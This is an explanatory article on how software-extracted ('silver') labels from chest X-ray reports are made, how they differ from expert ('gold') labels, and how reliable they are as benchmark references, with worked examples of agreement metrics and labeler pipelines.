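# Silver-standard labels from chest X-ray reports as a benchmark reference, and their reliability against expert labels

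## Radiology reports, labels and the meaning of "silver" and "gold"

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is an image of the lungs, heart, ribs and surrounding tissue. A radiologist, a physician who specialises in reading medical images, examines it and writes a report in ordinary prose. Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) for radiology need structured labels, which mark a finding such as pneumonia or a broken rib as present or absent in each X-ray.

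The large public collections of chest X-rays come with labels that software extracted from the reports. Developers train models on these labels, and evaluators score models against them, using the labels as the reference standard (the reference), the set of answers that count as correct. The reference's reliability depends on how often the software extracts the wrong label from a report and how often the reports differ from what experts see in the images.

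### What a report contains

The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* lists the usual reasons for ordering a chest X-ray: symptoms that may come from the heart or lungs, follow-up of a known disease, checks on life-support devices, and some preparations for surgery. The request must give symptoms or relevant history, which normally appear at the top of the report as the "indication".

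Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reprint a typical radiology report. The "indication" is possible pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma. The "comparison" line lists the earlier X-rays available to the radiologist. According to the "findings" section, a catheter port has not moved, and there is no consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The heart is of normal size, and the bulky outline of the central chest is unchanged since the last examination and fits the known lymphoma. The report ends with the "impression", a short conclusion, which here is a single line stating that there is no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia.

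The impression answers the question and leaves out the lymphoma, the most obvious abnormality in the image. That is good practice. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a report should answer any specific clinical question, compare the images with earlier ones where possible, and offer a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations) when appropriate. A report is therefore a message to a colleague, with hedges and omissions, rather than a complete list of what the image shows. Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* that the sentences in their source reports lean towards the question in the "reason for exam" line.

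### Why hospitals hold reports and not labels

The College treats the final report as the definitive record of an examination, and the hospital must archive it with the patient's file. Clinical care does not require a separate table of findings. Professional societies have promoted structured reporting, in which the radiologist fills in fixed fields. However, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues note in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (2026) that routine adoption remains limited and that many departments mix template text with free dictation.

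Most of the data in this field comes from one such archive. MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A study is one examination, often a frontal and a side view, with a single report. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, first identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then took all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years. (Rafferty and Rajan describe the collection as intensive-care data, which is a mistake.)

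When the Boston radiologists dictated their reports, they had a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier images. Before release, the team removed patient identifiers and the block of clinical information that the hospital's record system had added, so users know less about each patient than the radiologist did. The reports also vary in form. A companion paper, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), reports that 83.2% had an impression section. Another 12.2% had findings but no impression, and nearly all the rest had an equivalent passage without either heading.

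One pass of hand labeling over the MIMIC-CXR reports would take a radiologist roughly 2,560 hours, or 64 working weeks. This assumes the pace in the study by Fink and colleagues, where eight radiologists needed about 40 seconds per report to fill in 14 fields. The estimate is probably low, since those were template reports on a single question (blood clots in the lung, on CT scans). A single pass would not be enough either, because the radiologists got every field right in 95.0% of reports.

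Reading the images takes far longer than reading the reports. For *Building a Benchmark Dataset and Classifiers for Sentence-Level Findings* (2019), more than 42 radiologists re-read 16,910 chest X-rays at an observed speed of 20 images an hour. At that speed, one radiologist would need about 18,900 hours, more than nine years of full-time work, to read all of MIMIC-CXR, and a trustworthy reading needs more than one reader. Rafferty and Rajan call large-scale manual relabelling impractical, which seems right for images but may be a little strong for reports, since a well-funded project could pay for 2,560 hours.

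### Silver and gold

A labeler is a program that turns report text into labels using rules, a trained classifier or a large language model. A silver label is one that software produced, usually from the report, and that no expert checked individually. A gold label is one that a clinician made or corrected.

The terms "silver" and "gold" are older than these datasets. Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard*, worked on software that finds the names of genes, chemicals, diseases and species in biomedical abstracts. Hand-made gold collections were slow and costly to prepare and held a few thousand documents at most. The project therefore ran four automatic systems over 150,000 abstracts and kept an annotation where at least two agreed. When outside teams' systems were scored against this silver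 standard, the top two had trained on it, so their scores may reflect imitation as much as skill.

In chest X-ray work, "silver" usually means a weaker standard than that, because the labels often come from one program with no vote. *ChestPheNoT* (2026), for example, builds "silver" training data from 22,000 MIMIC-CXR reports using the output of a single labeler, CheXbert, and keeps separate "gold" sets for evaluation. *Chest ImaGenome Dataset* (Wu, Agu and colleagues, 2021) provides detailed annotations for 242,072 MIMIC-CXR images. It puts the automatic annotations in a folder named "silver_dataset" and those that clinicians validated or corrected in "gold_dataset", though neither "silver" nor "gold" refers to a measured level of quality.

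"Gold" also refers to two different kinds of expert label. A report-based label records what an expert takes the written report to mean. *Ran Score* (2026) had six thoracic radiologists independently label 300 MIMIC-CXR reports and kept each label that at least four of them agreed on. An image-based label records what an expert sees in the X-ray, usually without the report or the patient's history.

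Gold-standard labels based on the images take a lot of expert work to produce, as the REVEAL-CXR benchmark shows. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, recruited 17 chest radiologists from four countries and had three of them review each of 1,000 studies. At least two radiologists accepted the proposed labels in full for only 381 studies, and the final benchmark has 200. The readings were not fully independent of the reports, because the radiologists started from labels that a language model had extracted from the report text.

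### From the patient to the benchmark item

Several steps link a patient's condition to a published score based on silver labels. An X-ray captures part of the condition. A radiologist interprets the image, with access to the patient's history and earlier images, and writes a report. A labeler converts the report into silver labels. A benchmark builder then turns a label into a test item, such as the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" with the stored answer "no", and a model gains or loses a point on it.

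Two gaps in this chain need to be measured separately. The first is between the silver label and the wording of the report. For the lymphoma patient's X-ray, the CheXpert labeler, a widely used rule-based program, marked pneumonia as present although the radiologist had written the opposite. An expert can detect such an error by rereading the report, without opening the image.

The other gap, which even a perfect labeler would not narrow, is between the report and what experts see in the image. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), the same two radiologists labeled images without reports and reports without images. The radiologist who reviewed the disagreements attributed many of them to the missing clinical history. For example, someone who has only the image would label a pale area in the lung "lung opacity", while a colleague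 who knows the patient has a fever may well write "consolidation".

The radiologist who wrote the report knew more about the patient than the expert who labeled the image, so the image-based label is not necessarily more accurate. Neither reading can establish what the patient had without outside evidence, such as the later CT scans used to label nodules in a Japanese collection of 247 images.

### Measuring agreement

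Suppose a labeler has processed 100 reports for pneumothorax and an expert has read the same 100. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Expert: present | Expert: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler: present | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Labeler: absent | 3 | 94 | 97 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

With the expert as the reference, the usual measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
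|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of reports in which the finding is present | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that match the expert's | (2 + 94) / 100 | 96% |
| Precision | Share of the labeler's "present" labels that are right | 2 / 3 | 67% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of true cases that the labeler found | 2 / 5 | 40% |
| Specificity | Share of reports without the finding that the labeler marked absent | 94 / 95 | 99% |
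| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) | 0.48 |

The labeler's accuracy was 96% even though it missed three of the five cases, because the 94 correctly labeled negatives dominate the calculation. A program that answered "absent" all 100 times would score 95% and find no cases. This imbalance is normal in chest X-ray data. In the MIMIC-CXR training set, for example, the software labels mark pneumothorax as present in 4.1% of studies and fracture in 1.7%. When there are so few positive cases, a single one can also change recall substantially. Here, catching one more would have raised it from 40% to 60%.

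Kappa corrects for chance agreement. The labeler marks the finding as present in 3% of reports and the expert in 5%. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "present" in 0.15% of reports (0.03 × 0.05) and on "absent" in 92.15% (0.97 × 0.95), for a total of 92.3%. The observed agreement of 96% is 3.7 points above that, out of a possible 7.7, so kappa is 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the program that always prints "absent".

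Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with the majority of the three readers and found a kappa of 0.81 for hiatal hernia but 0.48 for airspace opacity. Each reader's own vote counted towards the majority, so these figures somewhat overstate agreement.

F1 depends on how common a finding is, which is a weakness when two references contain the finding at different rates. If the same labeler, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were given 95 reports with a pneumothorax and 95 without, it would find 38 cases and still raise one false alarm. Precision would rise from 67% to 97% and F1 from 0.50 to 0.57, although the labeler had not improved. Fytas and colleagues avoid F1 in their main comparison for this reason.

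They also use a weighted kappa, which suits labels on a scale from absent through uncertain to present. It penalizes a disagreement between "present" and "absent" four times as heavily as one between "present" and "uncertain". To show how much the results depend on the uncertain cases, they compute the unweighted kappa twice more, counting "uncertain" first as agreement with the definite label and then as disagreement.

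### One report, five labels

An invented report reads: "The right pleural effusion is smaller than on the previous examination. There is a new patchy opacity at the left lung base, and pneumonia cannot be excluded. No pneumothorax." A careful reader would label it like this.

| Finding | Label | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Present | Smaller than before, but still there |
| Lung opacity | Present | Stated outright, and new |
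| Pneumonia | Uncertain | "Cannot be excluded" |
| Pneumothorax | Absent | Explicit negation |
| Fracture | Not mentioned | No sentence about bones |

Pneumonia is the hedged finding, and how it is treated depends on the project's rules. In *Ran Score*, the radiologists excluded uncertain cases from the reference, so they would leave this one out. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, wanted labels that could trigger clinical alerts, and they put "cannot be excluded" in the same class as a positive statement.

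The fracture label stays blank, as it does for about 97% of studies in the MIMIC-CXR training set. The radiologist may have checked the ribs and seen nothing worth mentioning, or may have been thinking only about the lungs. Filling the blank with "absent" is therefore a guess, though it will be right for most patients.

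## How labels are extracted automatically from reports

Chest ImaGenome is a useful first example because its labels are more detailed than those of most other large chest X-ray collections, and its labeling pipeline has more steps where errors can occur. Better-known labelers, such as CheXpert, omit some of these steps and handle others differently.

### The Chest ImaGenome pipeline

Most labelers record only whether a report describes a finding as present or absent. Wu and colleagues' pipeline produces a scene graph for each frontal image, which also records the anatomical locations, the findings attached to each, and the changes since the previous exam. An object-attribute relation records that a location has or lacks a finding, such as "right lung: no pneumothorax". A comparison relation records that a location has improved, worsened or not changed.

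The pipeline does roughly the following:

1. Split the report into sections and keep the sentences from the findings and the impression. The reason for the exam goes into a separate field, so "evaluate for pneumonia" does not count as a finding.
2. Search each sentence for 271 named entities, using a vocabulary that two radiologists agreed on in advance.
3. Decide whether the sentence affirms or negates each entity. There is no third option.
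4. Apply filtering rules to ambiguous words. "Collapse", for example, can refer to a lung or to a vertebra.
5. Link each finding to a location in the same sentence, with a parser (a program that analyses grammar).
6. Check each pair against an ontology, a radiologist-built scheme of concepts and their relations, and repair obvious mistakes, such as a lung opacity in the mediastinum (the space between the lungs).
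7. Add the broader "parent" finding. If the right lung has consolidation, it also has lung opacity.
8. Group the relations by exam and, where several sentences concern the same location and finding, keep the last statement.
9. Attach a bounding box, a rectangle in the image, to each location.
10. Link any described change to the same location in the patient's previous exam.

An optional script settles contradictions within a report by using the last statement about a finding, while the stored files keep every sentence. Some of the Boston reports begin with a trainee's preliminary reading, followed by the final version that a senior radiologist approved, so the rule favours the approved version. However, if the findings section mentions a small effusion and the impression includes "no large effusion", the rule may wrongly discard the effusion.

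A program based on an anatomical atlas places the bounding boxes using the images, not the reports. About 7% of the boxes were missing or too small. Wu and colleagues corrected the boxes on 1,071 images by hand, trained a detection model on them to fix the failures, and then annotated another 303 images that still lacked boxes for the lungs or mediastinum. Each box marks an anatomical location rather than a finding, so the box for a small pneumothorax in the left lung surrounds the whole lung.

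The pipeline links each comparison in a report to the exam immediately before the current one. It discards comparisons in a patient's first report because the collection holds no earlier image. Wu and colleagues assume that few exams are missing from MIMIC-CXR. However, a radiologist may have compared the image with an older one or with one from another hospital, in which case the pipeline would link the change to the wrong exam.

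### The output

Each scene graph is a text file with three lists: the locations and their boxes, the findings at each location, and the comparisons. Each finding has a category, a "yes" or "no", and a name, as in `anatomicalfinding|no|pneumothorax`. On the dataset's web page, Wu and colleagues give the example "Right lung is clear without pneumothorax." From this sentence the pipeline derived three statements about the right lung: no lung opacity, no pneumothorax, and normal.

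The categories separate findings, such as consolidation, from diseases, such as pneumonia. Wu and colleagues warn that the disease labels depend most on the radiologist's inference and often require information from outside the image.

The 242,072 scene graphs in the silver set come from 217,013 reports. The average report yields seven locations and five kinds of finding or other attribute. The set also contains 678,543 comparison relations across 128,468 pairs of consecutive images, about five per pair.

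The radiologists wrote less than these totals suggest. For example, one sentence in the annotation sheets for the gold set says that mild pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) has improved. It fills twelve rows because it applies to four locations, and each location gets three labels: edema, lung opacity and abnormal. Misreading a single sentence can therefore produce a dozen wrong labels.

Images outnumber reports by about 25,000 because one exam can include several frontal images. If the radiologist saw a finding in only one of them, or only in the side view, the pipeline still assigns it to every frontal image from that exam.

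### One report, run through the pipeline

Here is an invented report. The patient's previous report, also invented, described an enlarged heart.

> Indication: Fever and cough. Evaluate for pneumonia.
>
> Findings: There is a moderate right pleural effusion. Adjacent consolidation has increased and may represent pneumonia. Heart size is unchanged. No pneumothorax.
>
> Impression: Worsening consolidation, possibly pneumonia.

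The table applies the published rules by hand, so the real software might differ in places.

| Text | Likely output | What a careful reader understands |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate right pleural effusion | Right lung: effusion | The same |
| Adjacent consolidation has increased and may represent pneumonia | Both lungs: consolidation, pneumonia and lung opacity, all worsened, with a "hedge" cue | Right lung only. The consolidation is definite and the pneumonia is possible |
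| Heart size is unchanged | Heart: no change | The heart is still enlarged |
| No pneumothorax | Both lungs: no pneumothorax | The same |
| Worsening consolidation, possibly pneumonia | As for the earlier consolidation sentence | Right lung only, as before |
| Nothing about the ribs | No entry | Unknown, probably normal |

The consolidation is on the right, next to the effusion, but the word "right" is in the previous sentence, and the pipeline links findings to locations only within a sentence. When a sentence has no location, the pipeline seems to fill one in. In the published example, it assigned "No pneumothorax identified" to the right lung. That default is correct for a general negation, but here it creates a false consolidation in the left lung, and the parent rule adds a false lung opacity. The ontology's rules cannot exclude this error, because consolidation can occur in the left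 lung. According to Wu and colleagues, errors in identifying the side cause most of the pipeline's false positives.

The enlarged heart is missing because the radiologist only implied it. Wu and colleagues saw many such cases in short reports that contain little more than "no change from previous". They point out that even perfect extraction from single reports would miss these findings. A program would also have to read the earlier report to recover them.

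The pipeline must store the possible pneumonia as "yes" or "no", and it can mark doubt only with an optional "hedge" cue. It applies this cue to the whole sentence, so the definite consolidation is also marked as hedged. A benchmark builder who ignores the cue treats the possible pneumonia as certain, but removing all hedged findings also removes the consolidation.

If a report does not describe a location, the output file has no entry for it. Looking up that location returns "False", which is easy to misread as "nothing wrong here". The pipeline also drops sentences that contain none of its target terms, so a report that describes a rib fracture in an unusual phrase looks the same in the output as one that never mentions the ribs.

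### Fourteen categories and four states: CheXpert and NegBio

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule-based labeler with simpler output, written for 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. It has 14 categories: 12 abnormalities, "Support Devices" (tubes, pacemakers and the like) and "No Finding". It marks each abnormality as positive, negative, uncertain or, if the text does not mention it, blank. It does not record locations or comparisons with earlier exams.

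The labeler first searches the text for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention in three passes, using rules that refer to the sentence's grammar. The first pass looks for certain expressions of uncertainty, the second for negation, and the third for other kinds of uncertainty. An uncertainty rule for "cannot exclude" has to come before the negation rule for "exclude", which would otherwise mark the pneumothorax in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as absent.

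If no rule matches, the mention counts as positive, so any negation that the rules do not anticipate is labeled as a finding. *CheXbert*, a later paper discussed below, reports that "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" produced a positive label for fracture. The same default probably explains the false pneumonia label for the lymphoma patient.

Finally, the labeler combines the mentions. A category is positive if any mention of it is positive, and otherwise uncertain if any mention is uncertain. Chest ImaGenome's script instead keeps the last statement, so the two systems can assign opposite labels to a report with contradictory statements. "No Finding" applies when no abnormality category is positive or uncertain, so a report that describes only a hernia, which is not among the categories, would get this label.

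NegBio is an older rule-based tool from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *NegBio* (2017) describes how a general medical program called MetaMap finds the mentions, and NegBio then searches a graph of the grammatical links between words for signs of negation or doubt. The graph lets NegBio connect words that are some distance apart. *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)* (2022) shows its output for the sentence "There is no pneumonia or pneumothorax", where NegBio correctly links "no" to "pneumothorax".

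The NIH used this method to label the 112,120 images in its ChestX-ray14 collection. The procedure discarded uncertain findings along with negated ones, and each published label is either yes or no. A "no" for pneumonia can therefore mean that the radiologist ruled it out, suspected it or did not mention it.

MIMIC-CXR comes with labels from both tools. Johnson and colleagues ran them on the impression, and used the findings section only when there was no impression. For the invented report above, the tools would process only "Worsening consolidation, possibly pneumonia" and leave the label for the moderate effusion blank. So for most MIMIC-CXR labels, "not mentioned" means only that the finding was absent from the impression.

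CheXpert and NegBio disagreed on no more than 2.6% of studies in any category. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because Johnson and colleagues gave NegBio the CheXpert phrase list. If a phrase is missing from that list, both tools miss the finding and appear to agree. They can also miss the same hedge. In one example report that Johnson and colleagues print, the radiologist wrote "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion", but the label is "Pleural Effusion" with no mark of uncertainty.

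### Learning from the rules: CheXbert

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with a trained classifier, *CheXbert*. They started from BERT, a language model that processes a whole passage at once, and gave it a separate output for each of the 14 CheXpert categories. They first trained it on the CheXpert labeler's output for about 190,000 reports, then on 1,000 reports labeled by radiologists, along with reworded copies made by translating those 1,000 reports into German and back.

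The CheXbert classifier is better than the rule-based CheXpert labeler at handling wording that no rule covers. The CheXpert labeler left cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) blank for "mildly enlarged heart" and marked it positive for a heart that was "slightly larger but still within normal range". CheXbert labeled both correctly. It also correctly interpreted "interval removal of PICC lines" to mean that the lines, a type of catheter, were gone.

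Some of this improvement came before the classifier had seen any expert labels. A version that Smit and colleagues trained only on the CheXpert labeller's output recognised the misspelling "cariomegaly", and it correctly read "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain, which the CheXpert labeller had not. It also made new mistakes, such as marking edema as uncertain in the phrase "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema", probably because of the "and/or". A classifier can thus avoid some of the errors in its training labels, but its own errors are harder to trace because it has no rules to look up and does not show which words led to a label.

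### Words and relations: RadGraph

A fixed list of 14 categories leaves out most of what a report contains, so *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) labels words and short phrases instead. It marks each one as an anatomical term or an observation, and each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect the labeled terms: "located at", "modify" and "suggestive of".

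This scheme suits the difficult sentence in the invented report. "Consolidation" would be labeled definitely present, "pneumonia" would be labeled uncertain, and a "suggestive of" relation would link consolidation to pneumonia. The uncertainty would apply only to pneumonia, whereas Chest ImaGenome applies it to the whole sentence.

Three radiologists annotated 500 MIMIC-CXR reports to train the RadGraph model, with one radiologist per report. The model then processed 220,763 more reports, producing silver-standard annotations of about 6.2 million terms and 4.4 million relations. To build a yes-or-no benchmark from these annotations, users must still decide which terms count as a given finding, such as pneumonia. RadGraph also does not process the history and comparison sections, so like the other systems it cannot determine what "unchanged" refers to if the findings and impression do not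 say.

### Large language models as labelers

Newer labelers use a large language model. MAPLEZ, introduced in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024), uses a 70-billion-parameter model without extra training. Its prompts cover one abnormality at a time and follow a decision tree. If the finding may be present, further prompts cover its location and severity, and the model also estimates the finding's probability from 0% to 100%.

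MAPLEZ checks 227,827 reports for 13 abnormalities each, which makes almost three million report-abnormality pairs. Its developers therefore limited most answers to about four tokens (words or parts of words) and did not use step-by-step reasoning. They also needed a model that could run on local computers, because the MIMIC-CXR data agreement restricts the use of cloud services.

One advantage over rules is that adding a finding requires a new name in the prompt rather than a new phrase list. The labels still depend on the developers' choices. MAPLEZ combines several findings, including pneumonia and edema, under "lung opacity". If a report rules out only pneumonia, the combined label is "not mentioned", because the lung could have some other opacity. If the report rules out lung opacity itself, the label is "absent".

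Language models now also label findings outside the 14 categories. In *Med-AR*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used a language model to expand the report-based label sets for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then scored image classifiers against the expanded labels, especially on rare findings.

*ChestPheNoT* (2026) shows how one labeler's output becomes training data for another. Its developers wanted a small model that would run inside a hospital and quote the report text behind each label. They used a 72-billion-parameter model to propose a quotation for each silver label from CheXbert, then discarded any quotation that did not match the report word for word and any finding left without a quotation.

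This filter catches invented quotations, but it does not test whether a quotation supports the label. Suppose CheXbert wrongly marks pneumonia as present for a report that says "no consolidation to suggest pneumonia". If the large model quotes those words, the false label passes the filter because the quotation is real.

The small model learned from these examples and then through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching the silver labels, including those CheXbert got wrong. The developers acknowledge that their model inherits CheXbert's errors and biases. It does not inherit all of them, though, since the largest version was slightly better than CheXbert at detecting findings in reports from the NIH.

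In 2019, Irvin and colleagues decided to label "heart size is stable" as uncertain, because the sentence does not show whether the heart is enlarged. CheXbert learned from their labels, ChestPheNoT learned from CheXbert, and the convention seems to have persisted. When ChestPheNoT marks a finding as uncertain, about two thirds of its quotations contain words like "stable" or "unchanged" and express no doubt on the radiologist's part.

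### "Uncertain" and "not mentioned"

Benchmarks usually need a yes or a no, so someone has to convert the other states, which vary by labeler.

| Labeler | Hedged finding | "Unchanged", with no other detail | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome | Yes or no, with an optional cue for the whole sentence | "No change" for the location, with the finding missing | No entry |
| CheXpert | Uncertain | Uncertain, if a rule matches | Blank |
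| CheXbert | Uncertain | Uncertain | Blank |
| RadGraph | Uncertain, for the specific term | No separate state | No entry |
| MAPLEZ | Uncertain, with a probability | Stable | Not mentioned |
| ChestPheNoT | Uncertain | Often uncertain | No entry |

MAPLEZ is the only one of these that separates a radiologist's doubt from a report that is merely unclear to the reader. ChestPheNoT was tested on human annotations that used the MAPLEZ categories, but this distinction was lost because "stable" was merged back into "uncertain" for the test.

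How uncertain labels are counted can change a benchmark considerably. In the MIMIC-CXR training set, 15,769 studies are labeled positive for pneumonia and 17,789 are labeled uncertain, so counting the uncertain studies as positive more than doubles the number of pneumonia cases.

No single rule for converting uncertain labels seems to work for every finding. Irvin and colleagues trained image classifiers with uncertain labels converted to "yes" or to "no", and tested them on 200 studies that three radiologists had labeled from the images. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Converting to "yes" worked better for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), with 0.858 against 0.811, while converting to "no" worked better for consolidation, with 0.932 against 0.899. The confidence intervals overlap, so the differences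 are only suggestive, but they would make sense if radiologists hedge about atelectasis when it is probably present and about consolidation when it is probably absent.

Counting a finding as negative when the report doesn't mention it affects far more labels. Irvin and colleagues did this in their summary of the CheXpert data, which lists 68.7% of studies as negative for atelectasis. Smit and colleagues counted unmentioned findings separately in nearly the same set of reports, and found that only 0.5% explicitly ruled out atelectasis.

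| Finding | Explicitly absent | Not mentioned | Explicit share of all "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 1,018 | 129,792 | 0.8% |
| Pneumonia | 1,851 | 168,055 | 1.1% |
| Fracture | 1,960 | 180,648 | 1.1% |
| Pleural effusion | 25,097 | 78,770 | 24% |
| Pneumothorax | 47,566 | 122,502 | 28% |

Radiologists often report that there is no pneumothorax, perhaps because it can be an emergency, but they rarely report that there is no atelectasis. In a benchmark built from these labels, more than 99% of the "no" answers about atelectasis would come from impressions that don't mention it.

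## How the expert-labelled reference sets are made

A gold set can reveal only some of the errors in silver labels, and how the experts made it determines which ones. In validate-or-correct annotation, the expert sees the software's output and confirms or changes it, which is quicker than labeling from scratch. Wu and colleagues chose this method for Chest ImaGenome because their resources were limited. They wanted to use the gold set to measure the quality of the silver labels and to benchmark other people's models.

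### The Chest ImaGenome procedure

Wu and colleagues drew 500 patients at random from those with at least two exams. Physicians checked the findings and locations in the report on the first exam, the comparison relations in the report on the second, and the bounding boxes on the images from both. Only one of the physicians was a radiologist, a specialist in emergency imaging. The radiologist and one other physician did all the work on the reports, and four physicians checked the boxes.

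In a pilot, annotators had looked for many kinds of finding in a whole report at once, which was slow and led them to miss a lot. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the task into single sentences in an Excel spreadsheet. It listed the findings that the pipeline had extracted from each sentence and marked the words behind each one. Annotators could scroll up and down to read the rest of the report. For findings, they worked in four steps:

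1. For each extracted finding, decide whether the sentence affirms or negates it, and correct the pipeline if necessary.
2. Check the locations that the pipeline found in the sentence. Remove wrong ones and add missing ones, looking back at earlier sentences if the side is unclear.
3. Filter the spreadsheet for sentences from which the pipeline extracted nothing, and label those by hand.
4. Mark complete statements, such as "the right lung does not contain a pneumothorax", as true or false.

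Both annotators did the first two steps and settled their disagreements together, but only one did the last two. To prepare the statements for step 4, a script combined the findings in each sentence with the locations in it and used the ontology to discard impossible pairs. The result is 21,594 object-attribute relations from 3,042 sentences.

The procedure for comparison relations was similar, except that the annotators also had the patient's whole previous report. They produced 5,156 relations from 638 sentences.

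### How far the gold set is independent of the silver set

Step 1 can catch a missed negation. Step 2 can catch a finding recorded on the wrong side, because a clinician, unlike the pipeline, can look back at the previous sentence. Step 3 can catch sentences that the pipeline missed entirely.

However, no step covers a finding that the pipeline missed in a sentence where it found something else. Suppose a report contains the sentence "Small left effusion, atelectasis and an old break in the seventh rib", and the pipeline recognises everything except the "old break". The spreadsheet correctly lists the effusion and the atelectasis, and the sentence never appears in the step 3 filter. A careful annotator might add the fracture anyway, but the published instructions do not require this, and step 4 uses only findings already in the spreadsheet.

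Every finding lost in this way makes the pipeline's recall look better than it is. In a hypothetical example, the reports contain 100 findings and the pipeline extracts 90. Of the ten it misses, four are in sentences with no extractions and six are in sentences from which it extracted other findings. The gold set would contain 94 findings, so measured recall would be 96% (90/94) instead of 90%. A better labeler that found the other six would be scored as having six false positives. The real loss may be much smaller.

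The gold set also uses the same ontology as the pipeline to remove impossible pairs of finding and location, so any pair the ontology wrongly excludes is missing from both the silver and gold sets.

Another possible problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. It should hardly matter for a clear sentence such as "No pneumothorax", but it is more likely to affect ambiguous sentences, where a clinician could defend either answer and the pipeline's answer is already filled in. Wu and colleagues did not publish a comparison with reports labeled from scratch, so the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would be fairly easy, because the dataset includes a file with every sentence from the 1,000 gold reports. A clinician could label 50 of those reports without seeing the pipeline's output and compare the results with the gold labels.

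The bounding boxes show how this kind of annotation can favour the software. Annotators saw the automatic boxes drawn on a small copy of the image and moved only those that looked wrong, which was 9.9% of the boxes for the left lung. The automatic and gold boxes for the left lung have an average overlap of 0.976, where 1 means identical, largely because most of the gold boxes are automatic boxes that a physician accepted. Physicians drawing boxes from scratch would probably have matched the software less closely.

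The annotators did not check the scene graph's cues for severity or for whether a finding is acute or chronic, so these cues have no gold labels. The severity cues include "hedge", which marks doubt. Annotators counted a probable finding as true, and Wu and colleagues considered uncertain relations beyond the scope of the project. The gold set therefore cannot be used to test whether the pipeline labelled a radiologist's doubt correctly.

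The choice of reports may also make the pipeline look more accurate than it is. Annotators checked findings only in each patient's first report in the collection. The pipeline cannot recover the findings from reports that contain little more than "no change". Such reports are probably rarer among first reports, because the radiologist is less likely to have an earlier image for comparison.

Finally, Chest ImaGenome's gold labels for findings are report-based, and no clinician checked whether the findings are visible in the X-ray.

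### What the figure 0.984 measures

Since one person made the final decisions in step 4, Wu and colleagues drew 500 sentences at random and had a second annotator label them too. Agreement between the two was 0.984. The same check for comparison relations gave 0.962. (A caption in the main paper refers to 500 reports, but according to the supplement it was 500 sentences, about a sixth of the total.)

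Wu and colleagues do not say whether 0.984 is raw agreement or a chance-corrected figure such as kappa, but it is high either way. If nine in ten statements were true, two annotators who each marked 90% of them true at random would agree on 82%, so a raw agreement of 98.4% would correspond to a kappa of 0.91.

The agreement figure measures only how consistently two clinicians judged the statements they were shown. If the pipeline missed a fracture and so left it off the list, neither annotator could mark it, and their agreement would not change. The figure also does not measure the accuracy of the silver labels, because two annotators can agree perfectly that the software is wrong.

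*Towards Predicting Temporal Changes in a Patient's Chest X-ray Images* (Kyung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is at least one later paper that cites the 0.984 as evidence that the silver labels are reliable, although that figure does not measure their reliability. The paper presents a model that predicts a patient's next chest X-ray from the previous one and the treatments and test results in between. Kyung and colleagues scored the predicted images with a classifier trained on Chest ImaGenome labels. The relevant figure is the silver labels' F1 of 0.939 against the gold set, which is in the same table of the Chest ImaGenome paper as the 0.984.

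Extraction errors matter more than usual in this project, even though the difference may look small. Kyung and colleagues report separate results for cases in which a patient's labels differ between the two X-rays, about 30% of their test set. An extraction error in either report can look like a change in the patient.

### Errors in the gold set

In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) found errors in the gold set while testing language models on it. They used 1,975 sentences from the 500 second-exam reports, including all those with a gold comparison relation. They had Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, label whether each sentence compares the image with an earlier one and, if so, whether the condition had improved, worsened or not changed. They then reviewed every sentence where the model's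 label differed from the gold set's.

| Cause of the disagreement | Is it a comparison? | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent gold labels | 58 | 48 |
| Model error | 30 | 27 |
| Wrong gold label | 15 | 1 |
| Change invented by the model | Not applicable | 1 |
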